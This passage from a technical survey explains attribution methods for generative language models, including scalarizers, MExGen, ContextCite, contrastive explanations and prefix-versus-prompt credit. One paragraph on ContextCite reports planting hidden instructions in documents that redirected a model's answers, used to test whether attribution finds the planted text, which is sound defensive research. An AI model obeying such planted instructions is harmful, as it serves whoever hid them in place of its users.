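where $M$ is the classifier and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$. With the model Qwen3-32B as editor, the rate was at least 97% for film reviews, which have two labels. It was 73% to 98% for news articles and 44% to 75% for pairs of sentences labelled by their logical relation. The formula counts any change of label, so an edit meant to turn a Sports article into a Business one would still count if the classifier called the result World.

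### What goes wrong with free text

An analyst can explain the choice of a single token as if it were a label, but with a vocabulary as large as GPT-5's (about 200,000 tokens), the explanation may not be very informative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods often give the most credit to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "walking". A single score combines the evidence for grammar, number, tense and meaning. Yin and Neubig instead compare the token with a chosen alternative.

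Explaining a whole answer is harder still, because a classifier gives a probability for every label, while generating text gives probabilities for only a few of the vast number of possible answers. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) note in *TextGenSHAP* that earlier attribution methods needed a list of candidate outputs in advance.

Even a list of likely answers would not be a list of classes, because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model replies to "Is the meeting still on, please?" with "Yes" (probability 0.30), "Yes, it is" (0.25), "No" (0.35) or "No, sorry" (0.10). The most probable text is "No", although the probability of an affirmative answer is 0.55. Suppose also that deleting "please" moves 0.20 of probability from "Yes, it is" to "Yes". An attribution for the exact text "Yes" then gives "please" a large negative score, although the probability of an affirmative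 answer is still 0.55 without the word.

One answer can also contain several claims. The hospital's model might write, "Order a blood count and a chest scan, and avoid penicillin." The patient's tiredness may account for the blood count, a cough for the scan, and a recorded allergy for the warning. Giving each word of the notes one score for the whole answer merges these three explanations.

The test of whether an edit succeeded also fails for open-ended text. Almost any edit to a prompt changes at least one word of a long answer, so a flipping rate that compares exact texts would be close to 100% for both useful and useless edits. When the model samples its tokens, the answer can change even without an edit. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that it is hard to set a threshold for a significant change in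 a model's prediction.

Even with fixed labels, it can be hard to tell whether a label has changed. Counterfactuals used as new training data must change a text's correct label, not just one model's prediction, so a person or a model has to judge whether they did. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of 15 models with those of 90 people on texts with two to four possible labels. Even the best model's flipping rate, the share of counterfactuals judged to have changed the label, differed from the human rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Judging whether two free-form answers differ in substance is unlikely to be easier.

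### The alignment problem

Averaging scores over free-text prompts requires a way to match their features, and matching them by position works poorly. The fifth word of "The patient is aged 82" is an age, while the fifth word of "Her cough began on Monday" is a day of the week, so an average score for position 5 describes neither. Token positions are even less reliable because models split some words into several tokens. In an example from Amara and colleagues, the fifth word of "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a" is "Himalayas", but the fifth token is "to".

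Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, studied this problem for circuits. Position can be used to match tokens across examples when a dataset is built from one template, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", because each token has the same role in every example. For more varied prompts, researchers often add up a connection's scores over all positions, which lets positive and negative scores cancel within a single prompt. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different parts of the data.

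One method uses a schema to divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though they differ in length. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages the sums over the prompts. In two models and three tasks, this produced a better trade-off between a circuit's size and how well it reproduced the model's behaviour. But the prompts need a common structure, with the same spans in the same order, which a day's requests to a chatbot don't have.

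Combining explanations across a dataset requires aligning outputs as well as inputs. "Yes" is reassuring in reply to "Is it safe to take these together?" but alarming in reply to "Is it dangerous to take these together?", and an average of the explanations for every "Yes" would mix the two meanings. Inputs to text classifiers also need aligning, since reviews, for example, vary in length and wording, but a class label means the same thing for every input.

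### Borderline cases

Whether class-based methods apply to a language model depends on its task. If the model must answer a yes/no question in one word, "Yes" and "No" are effectively labels. The analyst can explain the probability of "Yes" and test whether editing the prompt changes the answer to "No". Grouping examples by answer works if every prompt contains the same question about a different case, such as "Does this patient need a scan?", but not if the questions vary.

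The answer letters likewise provide a number and a test within a single multiple-choice question. They don't help group cases across questions, because option C is a different answer each time. An analyst could instead group the cases by the content of the chosen option or by whether it was correct. *JET* (2026) computes the probability of each candidate answer's full text rather than using letters, but this still requires a finite list of candidates.

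A model can also give a sentiment label as a sentence, such as "I'd say the reviewer enjoyed it." Because the wording is open, the analyst has to code the sentence into one of the fixed categories, positive or negative. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) assigned models' written replies to the options of an opinion survey. Simple text matching coded 55% of the replies correctly, while a classifier trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled examples coded 99% correctly.

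Refusals can also be worded in many ways, but a single "refusal" label may be too coarse. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, found that models responded to some harmless prompts much as they did to harmful ones. One such prompt was "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence included. The model could not comply because it lacked information, rather than because of a safety rule. An average explanation of "refusal" would mix these two reasons unless the analyst labeled them separately.

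A summary has no natural list of labels, but an analyst can create labels for one property, such as whether a summary of a patient's notes mentions their allergy. Class-based methods can then explain why the summary mentions or omits the allergy, but not the rest of its content.

These methods also apply to models that generate text when the task, or the analyst's coding of the outputs, yields a small set of categories that mean the same thing in every case compared. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adapts the coding to the task. To track a model's answer as it reasons, the researchers force it to answer after each step. They record the most probable option for multiple-choice questions and the most probable token for numerical ones. When the answer is a search query, they let the model write the query in full.

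### Treating the first token as the class

A common shortcut avoids coding by treating the first generated token as the class. For a multiple-choice question, the analyst reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" immediately after the prompt and takes the highest. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this once made sense because some earlier models had a final layer that allowed only the listed options, and others, such as GPT-3, followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* defends a more general version, in which an analyst picks any one token as the class and computes Shapley values for it. In its example, the most probable reply to "Is this the Krusty Krab?" starts with "No", at about 36%. The Shapley values would explain that token correctly but would leave out any denial that starts with a different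 word.

The shortcut works well when the opening indicates the kind of reply. Kainan and Zychlinski collected about 3,000 chats of four kinds: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary requests. A simple classifier identified the kind of chat from the first token's probabilities alone, with 97% to nearly 100% accuracy in seven models. For the two reasoning models, which normally write out their thinking before replying, the researchers first inserted an empty thinking phase. They labelled the chats by the type of prompt rather than by reading the replies, so the result mainly shows that the first token's probabilities reflect the type of prompt.

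The first token is a less reliable guide to an answer's content. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the first-token choice with the written answer in six models. When the prompt did not specify a format, the two differed on the opinion survey in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. The smaller model often refused to answer or opened with a phrase like "Sure". Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not remove it. These are old models, but newer ones can fail the same way.

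Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, on multiple-choice school science questions. When they read the model's answer from the option letters directly after the question, accuracy was 80.76%. When they added "Let me think step by step." and read the letters before the model had written any reasoning, accuracy fell to 45.48%. With the options shuffled, 93.54% of these readings still gave the first option. Letting the model finish its reasoning brought accuracy back to 75.24%. On one other dataset, however, the added sentence raised accuracy from 93.31% to 99.11%.

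In the questions with images, the added sentence reduced the combined probability of the answer letters to about 1.5 in a billion. An attribution for "A" at that point explains a token that the model would almost never write there. Low probability was only part of the problem, because without the sentence the letters were only about 14 times as probable, and their ranking still gave the right answer 83% of the time. An analyst therefore has to check the first-token choice against the written answer.

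In a reasoned answer, the first token may carry almost no information about the conclusion. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that solutions to maths problems usually open with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They made one model start with either its most probable opening token or its twentieth choice, about 50,000 times less probable. The model solved 87.69% of the problems with the most probable token and 85.41% with the twentieth. The opening influenced which solution the model wrote, but explaining why it began with "Let" does little to explain why it got the answer right.

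One fix is to read the answer letter later, after the model has done some reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts off a model's reasoning after each step, adds "The answer is (" and reads the probabilities of the four letters. This measures what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which can differ from its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports how well the final letter could be predicted from a small reasoning model's internal activations. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the prediction was right 29.4% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% achieved by always guessing the most common letter. At the end, it was right 91.5% of the time.

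Scoring the full text of each option, as *JET* does, is not guaranteed to fix the problem either. When Li and colleagues tried this on the science questions, adjusting for the length of the options, accuracy was only 52.32% without the added sentence and 55.41% with it. Reading the letter after the model has finished reasoning comes closer to the answer a user would see, but the input then includes everything the model has written, so the model's own words may partly explain the letter.

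## Turning generated text into a number that can be explained

An attribution method needs a number to split among the parts of the input. When an output has no label to supply that number, the analyst uses a scalarizer, a function that turns generated text into one number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and presents MExGen, which adapts LIME and Shapley values to long inputs and free-text outputs. The analyst removes part of the input, and the scalarizer measures how far the model has moved from its original output. Scalarizers measure this in different ways, so the choice of scalarizer can change which part of the input gets the highest attribution score.

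### Five scalarizers

Let $y^o$ be the original output, with $\ell$ tokens, and let $y$ be the output the model writes when it receives a reduced input $x$. If the analyst can read the model's probabilities, the obvious choice is the mean log-probability of the original output:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y^o_t \mid x, y^o_1, \dots, y^o_{t-1}).$$

When the output is a single token, $\ell = 1$ and the formula reduces to $\log p(y^o_1 \mid x)$, the same quantity that attribution methods explain for a classifier's label. For longer outputs, taking the mean instead of the sum keeps the scores of long and short answers on a similar scale. The analyst feeds the model the original answer and reads off how probable each token would have been, so the model generates no new text. The score therefore depends on exact wording, and it falls even if the model would now generate the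 same answer in other words.

This scalarizer also needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because removing part of the input can make an original token very unlikely. Some commercial services return only text, which is enough for the other four scalarizers, but each of those relies on a second model to compare $y$ with $y^o$.

Embedding similarity uses a model that turns each text into a single vector $e$, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

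$$S = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y^o)}{\lVert e(y) \rVert \, \lVert e(y^o) \rVert}.$$

Texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors, so the score can stay high when one text denies what the other asserts.

BERTScore gives every token its own vector, which depends on the words around it. It pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities, once in each direction:

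$$R = \frac{1}{|y^o|}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(y^o_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(y^o_i, y_j), \qquad S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In a long answer, one crucial word has little effect on the average token similarity. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the last has a similarity of 0.4, the average is 0.97, whether the last token is "the" or "penicillin".

BARTScore reuses the formula for the mean log-probability, but with an auxiliary model $h$ in place of the model being explained and the new output in place of the input:

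$$S = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p_h(y^o_t \mid y, y^o_1, \dots, y^o_{t-1}).$$

This score measures how easily the auxiliary model could write the original output from the new one. A new output that repeats the original and adds a false claim can still score well, because it contains everything needed to write the original.

The last scalarizer uses a model trained to estimate the probability that one text follows from another. MExGen's experiments combine the probabilities for both directions and convert the result to log-odds:

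$$\bar{p} = \sqrt{p(y^o \Rightarrow y)\; p(y \Rightarrow y^o)}, \qquad S = \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}.$$

If the score measured only whether the new answer follows from the original, a vague answer would score well, since "The patient needs a test" follows from "The patient needs a chest scan". Also measuring whether the original follows from the new answer fixes this. But an answer that contradicts the original and an answer on an unrelated subject can both score very low, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

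### A worked example

Suppose a model receives three sentences to summarize:

1. The council planned to close the bridge in May.
2. On Friday, councillors dropped the plan.
3. The bridge was built in 1931.

The model generates "The council will not close the bridge." The leave-one-out score of sentence $s$ is $\xi_s = S(x^o) - S(x^{(s)})$, where $x^o$ is the full source and $x^{(s)}$ is the source without $s$. The numbers below are invented.

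| Source | New summary | Mean log-probability of the original summary | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | The council will not close the bridge. | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| Without sentence 1 | The council has dropped a plan. | −1.48 | 0.70 |
| Without sentence 2 | The council will close the bridge. | −0.75 | 0.97 |
| Without sentence 3 | The council will keep the bridge open. | −0.42 | 0.93 |

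With the log-probability, the three sentences score 1.37, 0.64 and 0.31. With embedding similarity, they score 0.30, 0.03 and 0.07. Both scalarizers rank sentence 1 highest, because the summary doesn't mention the bridge without it, but they rank the other two in opposite orders.

Removing sentence 3 changes only the wording of the summary. With the full source, each of the summary's seven words has a probability of 0.9. Without sentence 3, "keep" becomes the most likely word after "The council will", and the probability of "not" falls to 0.1. This change alone lowers the mean log probability by 0.31, so the sentence about the bridge's age gets almost half as much credit as the sentence that reports the decision.

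Removing sentence 2 reverses the meaning of the summary, but the two versions differ by only one word and their similarity is still 0.97. An analyst who relied on this score would conclude that the bridge's age mattered more than the council's decision. Entailment log-odds would do better here, giving sentence 2 a score of 9.2 and sentence 3 a score of 1.7 if $\bar{p}$ is 0.99 for the unchanged summary, 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.01 for the reversal.

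### MExGen step by step

This example takes four runs of the model, but a news article may contain hundreds of phrases. MExGen keeps the number of runs roughly proportional to the number of units it scores and avoids scoring every phrase.

MExGen begins by using a grammatical parser to split the input into units, which can be sentences, phrases of at most ten tokens, or words. The analyst can exclude parts of no interest, such as punctuation, the system prompt or, in question answering, the question. MExGen removes a unit by deleting it.

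It then scores the units by leave-one-out or by one of two methods that also delete several units together. The first, L-SHAP, is a version of the Shapley value that considers only nearby units. Let $N_s$ contain the $M$ units on either side of unit $s$. The score averages the effect of deleting $s$ when up to $K$ of these neighbours are already missing:

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\, |A| \le K} \binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})\bigr].$$

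Here $x^{(A)}$ is the input without the units in $A$. With one neighbour on each side and $K = 2$, the analyst measures the effect of deleting $s$ in four situations: both neighbours present, only the left missing, only the right missing, and both missing. The number of situations to test per unit does not grow with the length of the text, as it does for exact Shapley values. But if a distant sentence repeats the same fact, L-SHAP never deletes the two together and may give both low scores.

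The second method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that needs less computation. By default, LIME makes thousands of altered copies and may delete any number of units from each. C-LIME makes about five or ten copies per unit and deletes at most two or three units from each, so the copies stay close to the original.

Finally, MExGen refines the most important units. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1,

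$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1,$$

and splits the units that are among the top $k$ and reach a threshold. With scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the rescaled values are 1, 0.25, −0.5 and −1, so a threshold of 1/3 selects only the first unit. MExGen then scores the mixture of large and small units again. If an article has 20 sentences of five phrases each, splitting three of them gives 32 units instead of 100. The drawback is that MExGen never examines a decisive phrase on its own if its sentence scored low in the first round.

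### Automated and human tests of MExGen

To measure faithfulness, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and plotted how far the output score fell as they did so. A larger area under this curve means that the explanation ranked the influential parts higher. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

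| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
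| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Each row covers 500 or 1,000 examples, and the numbers are comparable only within a row. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out was usually close behind the more elaborate methods, which suggests that much of the advantage over PartitionSHAP came from the choice of units. The algorithm also matters, since C-LIME clearly outperformed ordinary LIME for DistilBART on XSUM with the same units and number of runs.

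For these results, the researchers used the same scalarizer to produce and test the explanations, which favours any method that tracks that scalarizer closely. They therefore also tested the explanations from each scalarizer using the others. Matching scalarizers generally gave the best results, but explanations based on log-probability did well in every test. In some cases C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP even with a mismatched scalarizer.

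The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary they had just written. With log-probability as the measure, Granite-3.3-8B's own rankings scored 9.5 on XSUM, against 18.9 for C-LIME. With BARTScore as the measure, the gap for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM was much smaller, at 13.5 against 14.1.

Human judgments differed from the automated test results. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% chose the one based on log-probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. Neither method's rating differed significantly from that of PartitionSHAP, which had done much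 worse in those tests on the same model and dataset.

The participants saw only the highlighted text and the summary, so they could not check what had influenced the model's output. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, warns that a highly plausible explanation may misrepresent a model's internal logic. The user study is therefore good evidence of which explanations people find convincing, but the deletion test is better evidence of faithfulness.

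### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes an answer to the documents the model received with the question. It divides these into sources, usually sentences, and looks for the ones that caused the model to write a particular statement. These may differ from the sources that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement without supporting it. A sentence that states a fact may also get a score near zero if the model had already learned that fact in training.

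ContextCite keeps or removes each source at random with equal probability, and computes the probability $f(v)$ of the original statement. The vector $v$ has a 1 for each source that remains and a 0 for each that is missing. After $n$ such trials, ContextCite fits a linear model to the log-odds:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

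The weights $w_j$ are the attribution scores. The last term, a LASSO penalty, sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, even in a long context. It also keeps the number of trials low, since that number grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

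Random removal works better than leave-one-out when sources repeat each other. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 3 if either is present and −3 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A linear fit to the four combinations, without the penalty, gives each a weight of 3. This identifies the right sentences, but the fit wrongly predicts log-odds of 4.5 when both are present and −1.5 when both are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few trials to check whether the linear model predicts them.

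Two tests evaluated ContextCite. The first removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in the statement's log-probability. The second removed sources at random over many trials, added up the scores of those that remained, and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. The tests covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news dataset. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Leave-one-out needs one run per source, and contexts in TyDi QA, one of the datasets, averaged 166 sentences.

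In another experiment, the researchers planted a known cause by adding hidden instructions to documents. These instructions changed Llama-3-8B's answer in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. On 20 handwritten attacks against Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method can find a single dominant cause, but ordinary answers often have several weaker ones.

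Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. The same problem affects MExGen and any other method that deletes text.

### Captum, TextGenSHAP and gSMILE

Other tools differ mainly in what they score and how much access to the model they need. Captum, a software library from Meta, scores the summed log-probability of an output that the model wrote or the analyst supplied. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply it to a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, whose interests include "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Captum can replace words with plausible alternatives, such as another first name, instead of deleting them. The name "Dave" scored 0.47 for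 golf and −0.45 for cooking, a possible sign of gender bias. Captum's methods that change the input need the output probabilities, while its gradient methods need the model's weights.

TextGenSHAP, the method of Enouen and colleagues, hides random sets of input tokens and records the answers the model generates, instead of fixing one output in advance. A token's score for an answer is the average increase in that answer's probability when the token is restored, with decreases counted as zero, so the method requires output probabilities. It also reuses earlier answers as guesses for the next ones, which helps cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes.

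gSMILE needs only the text of the output. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, measure how far the words of one output would have to move in embedding space to become the words of another. They then fit a weighted linear model to these distances. A distance has no direction, so a high score means that a word changed the output, but not how. They tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the quality of the attributions and the models' published benchmark results. That is weak evidence, because a model can do well on benchmarks without the highlighted words being the ones that drive its output.

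### Explaining one output instead of another

A contrastive explanation says why the model produced one output, $a$, instead of a named alternative, the foil $b$. The number to explain is

$$\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(b \mid x).$$

Take the sentence "Katherine can't help herself", with "himself" as the foil. Suppose the model gives "herself" a probability of 0.40 and "himself" 0.02, so the difference in log probability is log 20, or 3.0. Without "Katherine", both have a probability of 0.15 and the difference is zero, so "Katherine" scores 3.0. Without "help", both probabilities fall tenfold and their ratio stays the same, so "help" scores zero. An ordinary attribution for "herself" would give "help" 2.3 and "Katherine" 1.0, because "help" makes any reflexive pronoun more likely.

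Yin and Neubig tested this idea in 2022 on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are tiny by current standards. They used sentence pairs like the one above, covering 12 grammatical patterns, and wrote rules to mark the word that determines the correct form. Contrastive explanations generally ranked that word higher than ordinary ones did, and for most methods this advantage grew with the word's distance from the prediction. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the model relies on the marked word. If the model used a different cue, a faithful explanation would score badly.

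In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, giving 4,000 answers. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With a common gradient method, ordinary explanations raised this to 64.0% and contrastive ones to 65.6%. With a method that erases words, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. The gains from contrast were statistically significant but small.

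Later work extended contrastive explanation to whole responses. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for a small edit to the prompt that produces a sufficiently different response:

$$\min_{x}\; d(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0, \mathrm{LLM}(x_0), \mathrm{LLM}(x)\bigr) \ge \delta.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, $d$ counts the replacements, and $g$ is a scoring function that the user chooses. For instance, $g$ could measure how strongly the new response contradicts the old one, or how much less helpful the new response is. In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" made Llama 3.1 8B give the opposite answer. The method needs only the text of the responses. It finds an edit that was enough to change the answer, but it does not give each word a score.

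Luss and colleagues compared CELL with prompting a language model for a minimal edit, using 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 news articles. A language model acting as judge preferred CELL's edits, and an entailment model detected far more contradictions in the resulting responses. The second result is less surprising because CELL used an entailment model to search for contradictions.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them. It rewrites both the preferred and the rejected response to see which edits change the model's preference.

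### Choosing the foil

The foil is part of the question, so changing the foil can change the correct answer. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", Yin and Neubig found that the word "dog" made the model more likely to predict "barking" over "crying", while "stop" made it more likely to predict "barking" over "walking". Similarly, a doctor might ask why the hospital's model recommended a chest scan instead of an X-ray, or instead of no test at all. The patient's history of smoking might explain the first choice, and a cough might explain the second.

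Who should choose the foil depends on the explanation's purpose. A doctor can name the test they had expected. An auditor looking for bias might use the recommendation the model gives for an otherwise identical patient of a different age. For their study of human guesses, Yin and Neubig took half their word pairs from grammar tests and the other half from words that GPT-2 often confused. A researcher with no particular question could use the model's second most probable output, but this is often a rewording of the first.

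The freedom to choose the foil also makes it possible to hide influences on the output. If a patient's age makes both a scan and an X-ray more likely to the same degree, age scores zero in a comparison between them, even if it is the main reason the model recommended any imaging. A foil that the model would almost never produce can also give a large contrast that explains little about the actual choice. An analyst should therefore state the foil, who chose it and how probable it was.

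### The second model's judgment

A serious objection to most scalarizers is that they rely on a second model. With embedding similarity, for example, the attribution explains the combined behaviour of the model that generated the text and the embedding model. In the bridge example, the summarizer used sentence 2 correctly, but the sentence got almost no credit because the embedding model represented "will close" and "will not close" as nearly the same. CELL's preference score has the same problem, since it comes from another model that compares how helpful the responses are.

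Log-probability avoids a second model, but it isn't neutral either, because it counts a change of wording as a change of answer. One response is to choose the scalarizer that fits the question, using log-probability for questions about exact words and entailment for questions about meaning.

Another option is to compare several scalarizers and report how well they agree. For C-LIME explanations of DistilBART on XSUM, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.91 between scores based on BERTScore and those based on embedding similarity. Scores based on log-probability correlated at only 0.58 with each of these and 0.43 with those based on BARTScore. For L-SHAP explanations of Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, the correlations between log-probability and the text-only scalarizers were 0.44 to 0.47. Agreement among text-only scalarizers therefore does not guarantee agreement with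 the model's own probabilities.

Scalarizers can also agree closely because they share a source of error. BERTScore and entailment correlated at 0.87 in the XSUM test, but both used the same underlying model. BARTScore and a close variant, which also shared a model, correlated at 0.95. Comparing scalarizers is more informative if they use different models and work in different ways.

For an instance-level explanation, the analyst also needs to know how well the scalarizers agree on that case. In the bridge example, log-probability ranks the sentences 1, 2, 3 and embedding similarity ranks them 1, 3, 2, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. Publishing the new summaries next to the scores would let readers see which ranking to trust, because "The council will close the bridge" is clearly not a small change.

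## Separating the influence of the prompt from that of the model's own earlier words

Each word a language model generates becomes part of the input for the words that follow. An attribution for the tenth word of an answer can therefore give credit to the model's previous nine words as well as to the prompt. This problem doesn't arise with a classifier, because its label isn't fed back as input and the attribution divides credit only among the features it was given. Whether an attribution should credit the model's own earlier words depends on what the analyst wants to know.

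### Three questions about one translation

In this example, the model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table shows how probable each French word is when the analyst removes one earlier word and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The numbers are invented.

| Word removed | Le | chien | est | noir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "dog" (prompt) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
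| "black" (prompt) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| "est" (generated prefix) | 0.90 | 0.80 | – | 0.02 |

Suppose the analyst asks which earlier words helped the model predict "noir". These could come from the prompt or from the model's own output. Removing "est" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.90 to 0.02, because a verb should follow "Le chien". The leave-one-out score of "est" is log(0.90/0.02) = 3.8, which is higher than the score of 3.4 for "black".

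The analyst might instead ask which prompt words mattered to "noir", given that the model had already written "Le chien est". Only the prompt words are then scored, and "black" still scores 3.4 while "dog" scores zero.

A third question is which prompt words support the French sentence as a whole. Adding up the changes in log-probability over its four words gives 5.0 for "dog" and 3.4 for "black".

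The right answer is "est", "black" or "dog", depending on which of these questions is asked. Nguyen shows the same shift with Integrated Gradients, which attributed "noir" mostly to the model's own earlier words, "Le chien est", when all earlier tokens were considered, but mostly to "black" when only the prompt was.

### The attribution contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a generative model has no fixed meaning until the analyst states the question it answers. That statement is the attribution contract. It has five elements, whose symbols spell SCOPE:

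- $\mathcal{S}$ is the model score that the method divides up, such as a token's probability or log-probability.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is what stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the model's input at its real value, but the method never deletes, replaces or fades it.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the output to explain, which may be one token, a passage or the full answer.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the process that generates the text.
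- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of features that are eligible to receive credit.

In all three cases, the model writes the translation one token at a time from left to right, but the other elements differ.

| Question | Score | Fixed | Output | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What predicted "noir"? | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | Nothing | "noir" | Prompt and prefix |
| Which prompt words mattered, given the prefix? | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | "Le chien est" | "noir" | Prompt |
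| Which prompt words support the sentence? | $\log p(y_{1:4} \mid x)$ | The French sentence | The French sentence | Prompt |

The first two rows have the same score and the same output. A heat map captioned "log-probability of *noir*" could therefore belong to either.

The generation process matters more for diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. Many of them start with fully masked text and fill in the blanks over several passes. If such a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, an analyst can ask in which pass the model settled on "Paris" over other cities. The eligible features are then the passes, so deleting words from the prompt would not test the explanation.

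An analyst has to choose which question to ask based on the purpose of the explanation, because the contract doesn't determine it. The contract does show when two methods measure different things. For example, ContextCite gives credit only to documents in the prompt, so it can disagree with a method that also gives credit to the generated prefix without either being wrong.

### The self-attribution fallacy

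The self-attribution fallacy is drawing a conclusion about the prompt from credit assigned to the model's own words. In Nguyen's example, a company's 2017 report mentions that the chief executive is in her thirtieth year at the firm, and the model's summary invents a fact, saying that the firm "was founded in 1987". An analyst runs an attribution method on "1987" that can assign credit to any earlier token. Most of the credit goes to "was founded in" and very little to the report, so the analyst concludes that the report had nothing to do with the error.

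The map is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. "Was founded in" would make almost any year likely, so it explains little about why the model produced this one. To find out whether something in the report led to the date, the analyst has to hold the summary up to that point constant and attribute the date only to words in the report. The sentence about the chief executive might then stand out.

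The two readings suggest different repairs. If the model made up the date from its own preceding words, the repair is to change how it generates text, perhaps by making it check each date against the source. If it misread a sentence, the repair is to reword that sentence. However, when the prefix is held fixed, the scores add up to the prompt's contribution given that prefix, so they can't show whether the prompt mattered more than the prefix did.

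### How much the choices change the scores

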